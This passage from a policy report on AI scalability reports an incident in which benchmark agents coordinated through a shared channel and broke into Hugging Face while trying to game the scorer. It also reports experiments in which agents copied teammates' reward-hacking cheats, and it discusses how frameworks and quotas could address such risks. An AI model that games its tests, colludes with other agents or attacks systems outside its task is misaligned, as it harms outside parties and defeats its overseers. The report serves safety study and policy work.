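Claude's instances in that campaign worked under human direction, but in July 2026 agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal system. About 700 of those agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

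To study the motives, METR had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. In 97 cases the agent was interested in the program that scored its work, and in 89 it was looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Shared infrastructure or passwords came up in 66 cases, orders from another agent in 25, and helping other agents in 21. One agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

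Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the task. They did not simply submit them, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. Hundreds of them acted on the same false belief, which is the kind of shared error that makes many copies fail at the same time.

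Contact between agents seems to have mattered more than their total number. The 1,200 agents in contact were only a few percent of those launched. Among them, participation rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent on 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. If the agents had acted independently, that discovery would not have affected the others.

There is also some evidence that having many agents helped. Agents near the end of their budgets sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the rest, and METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. But METR had no smaller group for comparison, and in the period it studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

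Several other causes contributed to the incident. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and about 95 percent of the participants were instances of an unreleased model that METR describes as highly persistent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that existing safeguards failed. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). With better isolation or monitoring, the same number of agents might have done no harm outside OpenAI.

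### Testing whether cheating spreads

An experiment can separate the effect of contact from these other causes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them instances of the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

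Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams with a shared record of each other's work, 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a provider that tested only single instances would have missed most of this behaviour. Checking the work gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated anyway.

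Vaid also tested team size separately and found that a larger team did not in itself make agents more dishonest. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid set one agent to cheat and 64 to be honest, leaving 191 free to choose. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30 percent three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. If the 191 had cheated independently at the rate for large teams with an empty record, about two would have cheated. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the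 others.

Some of the rise from 2 to 44 percent may have had another cause, because in a separate experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail the faulty test. But that is too small an effect to explain most of the rise. The formula for independent events can therefore badly underestimate how many copies will misbehave when they can see each other's work.

The same channel can also carry warnings. When the honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, cheating in the networks stood at 12 percent instead of 30 percent after three rounds. Cheating also did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while seeing a single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent. That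 ranking may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

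## How do providers, regulators and critics treat scalability?

When AI companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release, they mostly measure the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. They usually consider how many copies of the model are running, how fast they work and how they interact only as reasons why a capability is dangerous.

### Scale in safety frameworks

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework addresses this concern about scale by testing what the model can do. The "Critical" level for AI self-improvement does include a measure of time, which is whether a new generation of models can be developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.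 This measures the pace of research, not how quickly the model produces outputs or how many instances run at once.

Published studies compare company practice with whole measures of the Code, and scalability is one entry on a list, with no measure of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others with Measure 2.1, and its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) does the same for Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of company documents for precedents, which found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures in a draft of the Code. Such a passage may show that a company looks for sources of risk without showing that it considered how fast a particular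 model runs.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, shows in more detail how a company might apply the entry. It lists "compute parallelization" among the affordances to consider but omits the Code's other two examples, rapid inference and high-volume data processing. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

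The template's first risk tier for cyberattacks also includes cost. A model reaches the tier if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. However, METR's proposed test for this tier leaves out cost. A model passes if it solves at least half of its attempts at hacking problems that take a median expert eight hours. Suppose an expert charges €800 for such a problem, while one model costs €8 per attempt and another costs €8,000. Both models could pass the test, although only the first meets the tier's cost condition. An attacker with €80,000 could make 10,000 attempts with the first model and ten with the second.

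The example scenarios in METR's August version include parallel action, such as simultaneous attacks on several electricity substations. The trigger points for light evaluations include each doubling of effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and each time a model is given new tools, but not increases in speed or the number of instances. However, the template requires a full assessment after any material change in affordances, so a large increase in parallel use could still trigger one.

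Commentary on the Code tends to mention the scalability entry in passing, if at all. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos praised the lists of capabilities, propensities and affordances as a whole, calling them "pretty state-of-the-art". *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) names scalability only in a list of examples.

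It is still unclear how strictly the AI Office will apply the entry. Testing a model at scale takes a lot of computing power, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its goal of 140, and that its strategy for obtaining computing power remained unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has priority access to national supercomputers.

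### Capability tiers or estimates of harm

The Code makes metrics other than capabilities optional, so a provider can decide how much weight to give scale in its risk tiers. Some risk specialists would set limits on the harm itself. METR cites one framework that would set the limit at a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Scalability would affect decisions under such a limit. If each independent attempt at an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of success, as in the earlier example, a 10 percent limit would allow about 105,000 attempts a year. If a faster version of the model led attackers to make ten times as many attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to 65 percent, and the provider would have to add safeguards. A tier based only on capabilities would not require the provider to add any, because the faster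 model is no more skilled.

A provider cannot know how many attempts attackers will make, and it can only roughly estimate the chance of success per attempt. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare outputs were off by a factor of about 50 on average. An error of that size would move the limit in the example to 2,100 attempts or to 5.3 million. A provider eager to release its model could choose figures from this range that favour release, and the AI Office would struggle to prove them wrong. A capability test is much harder to manipulate because outside evaluators can repeat it before release.

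Capability tiers also cover scale indirectly, since a model that can attack a company without human help can attack many companies. METR justifies its first cyber tier partly by arguing that such a model could make attacks so frequent and large that they overwhelm defences. But this argument holds only if the model is cheap enough to run repeatedly, which the eight-hour test does not measure.

A provider could combine the two approaches by using capabilities to choose a model's safeguards and estimates of scale to decide how strict they should be. METR's November version moves in this direction by adding a second cyber tier, for models that can solve problems that take an expert 40 hours, and requiring rate limits and usage quotas that prevent "sustained campaign-style operations". METR also notes that providers may use criteria other than tiers for risks outside the four specified ones.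 For mass surveillance, for example, a provider could directly limit how much personal data a customer processes.

### Training compute as the trigger

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift towards inference could undermine rules based on training compute, such as the Act's threshold. If developers improve results by running a model for longer on each task, a model below the threshold could match one above it.

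Ord's argument is also partly reassuring. If human-level work takes a great deal of inference, the same hardware can run fewer copies, so the first human-level models would have less impact. In the earlier example, the computation used for training could keep 32,000 instances running for a year. If each task took 100 times as many tokens, those instances would complete only as much work as 320 did before. Ord also expected open weights to matter less, because anyone who downloads them must still pay for inference. Falling prices would erode both effects. Epoch AI measured a 40-fold yearly decline in price for one set of science questions, and at that rate a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in about 15 months.

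Developers can also use inference during training, for example by having a model write solutions that its successor learns from. Ord considered the effects of this harder to predict. The Act covers part of this use, since Recital 111 includes computation used before release for synthetic data and fine-tuning in a model's total training computation.

One argument for the training-compute threshold is that a provider knows its training compute before release, whereas inference compute varies from customer to customer. A threshold for total inference would also fail to identify the more dangerous use, because a chatbot company with millions of light users may use more than an attacker with one very long run. The Commission can also designate a model below the training threshold as posing systemic risk. And extra inference is an expensive substitute for a better model, at least in hacking, where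 the AI Security Institute found that each tenfold increase in inference added about the same amount of progress.

These points support the threshold as a first filter, but they do not show that models below it are safe. Gardhouse and colleagues describe laws in California and New York that base the strictest duties on the developer's characteristics instead. This avoids some of the difficulty of classifying models, but the laws apply to large developers, so they may miss a small company with a very capable agent.

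### Small models in large numbers

Small models usually need the least computation to run in bulk, and they are the least likely to reach the threshold. Training a model with one billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6×10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. An operator could run about 3.2 million instances of this model for a year with the computation needed to run 32,000 instances of a 100-billion-parameter model. The small model might write adequate fraudulent messages, but the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

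Two studies for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, consider whether less advanced models can pose systemic risks. Independent experts wrote both using the third draft of the Code, and the studies do not represent the Commission's position. In one of them, Vanschoren argues that high capability is not the same as high risk, and that regulators could overlook models that are risky because of their tendencies, their setting or their "scale of use". The study therefore proposes classifying models by their results on safety benchmarks as well as by their capabilities.

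However, safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren would first screen all models with cheaper tests. Models below a minimum capability would generally not be tested further unless they showed warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or were intended for a sensitive field such as medicine. Vanschoren reasons that lower capabilities would probably limit widespread harm. This is plausible for designing weapons, where a weak model may fail however often it tries, but much less convincing for fraud, where a modest success rate can be enough if each attempt costs almost nothing. Screening for manipulation might catch some weak models that could be used for fraud, but it would test how persuasive a model is, not how cheaply someone can run it.

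The other study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Under its proposal, providers would report how many users sent a model more than a set number of requests each month. The researchers reject counting total requests because one user can make many.

That choice suits their main concern, which is bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political issue may influence each user only slightly, but the effect on society grows with the number of users, while another 10,000 requests from the same person add little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that even a model far from the technological frontier can cause such harm. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly occurring already.

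Their measure would miss most of what makes scalability dangerous. A fraudster who writes to a million people from 1,000 instances on one account counts as one user, and the recipients do not count because the definition excludes people who only encounter a model's output. The study also leaves out individuals who host a model for their own use, which is reasonable because they add little to the number of users. But one such person could rent enough chips to run thousands of copies. A regulator would need figures for tokens or simultaneous instances per customer to detect this kind of use, and would still miss copies that people run on their own hardware.

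### Can tests of one model detect risks from many?

Common benchmarks provide little evidence about scalability. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make up facts. Only 31 questions tested offensive hacking, five tested autonomy, and none tested self-replication or collusion with other AI models.

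Prandi and colleagues did not include scalability in their count because they did not map affordances, which they describe as arising from the interaction between a model, its interface and its users. Ordinary exam questions could not measure scalability, because a model's score does not depend on how fast it answers or how many copies are running.

But the study does not show that providers never test many instances together. It covers only public benchmarks and leaves out coding tests. According to the study, companies also commission specialised evaluations from groups such as METR, often in confidence. Providers could also run better tests before release, similar to Vaid's experiments, which measured how cheating spread between agents in networks of 256.

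Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem in the Act, which regulates models and systems as separate products with fairly stable risks, even though an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and environment. Model providers cannot foresee every agent their customers will build. Businesses that use agents perhaps have the most control over them, yet the Act gives these businesses comparatively light duties. As an example of harm from interaction between systems, the article cites pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise profit margins. Testing one algorithm by itself would probably not have revealed the collusion.

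The criticism is strongest for interactions between agents. Speed and volume are easier to observe. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can measure each customer's token use and the number of instances running at once, even without knowing what the customer has built. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Code's approach "comparatively comprehensive", because providers must test how models behave as part of larger systems with tools. They are more doubtful about outside evaluations at set intervals, which can miss misuse that develops gradually.

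### What a provider can limit

A provider that hosts its own model can limit its use without recognising each harmful request. Suppose an attacker needs a million attempts at 10,000 tokens each. A quota of 10 million tokens a day would limit one account to 1,000 attempts a day, so the attack would take almost three years. With 100 accounts, it would take ten days. Quotas therefore depend on identity checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. METR's second cyber tier combines quotas with background checks and real-time monitoring.

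Strict quotas would also hinder defenders. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used up to 400 million tokens a minute, a rate that would exhaust the same daily quota in 1.5 seconds. Providers can reduce this problem by giving vetted customers higher limits, a form of staged access, which the Code lists as an example of a mitigation under Measure 5.1. Gardhouse and colleagues find staged access promising, but object that once a provider has granted access, it has no leverage over how customers build the model into agents. Quotas partly address this problem because they still limit what those agents can do, though they offer little protection against an attack that needs only a few attempts.

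All these controls fail if someone steals the weights or the provider publishes them. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and choose how many instances to run and how fast. For this reason, METR's template requires strong protection against theft before development begins on a model expected to reach either cyber tier. It also sets a default against publishing the weights of a model in the second tier. A provider that plans to publish can first remove dangerous material from the training data and test the model with as much inference compute as a likely attacker could afford. After publication, the number of instances depends on who can obtain enough chips, so only the companies that sell or rent chips could still impose a limit.
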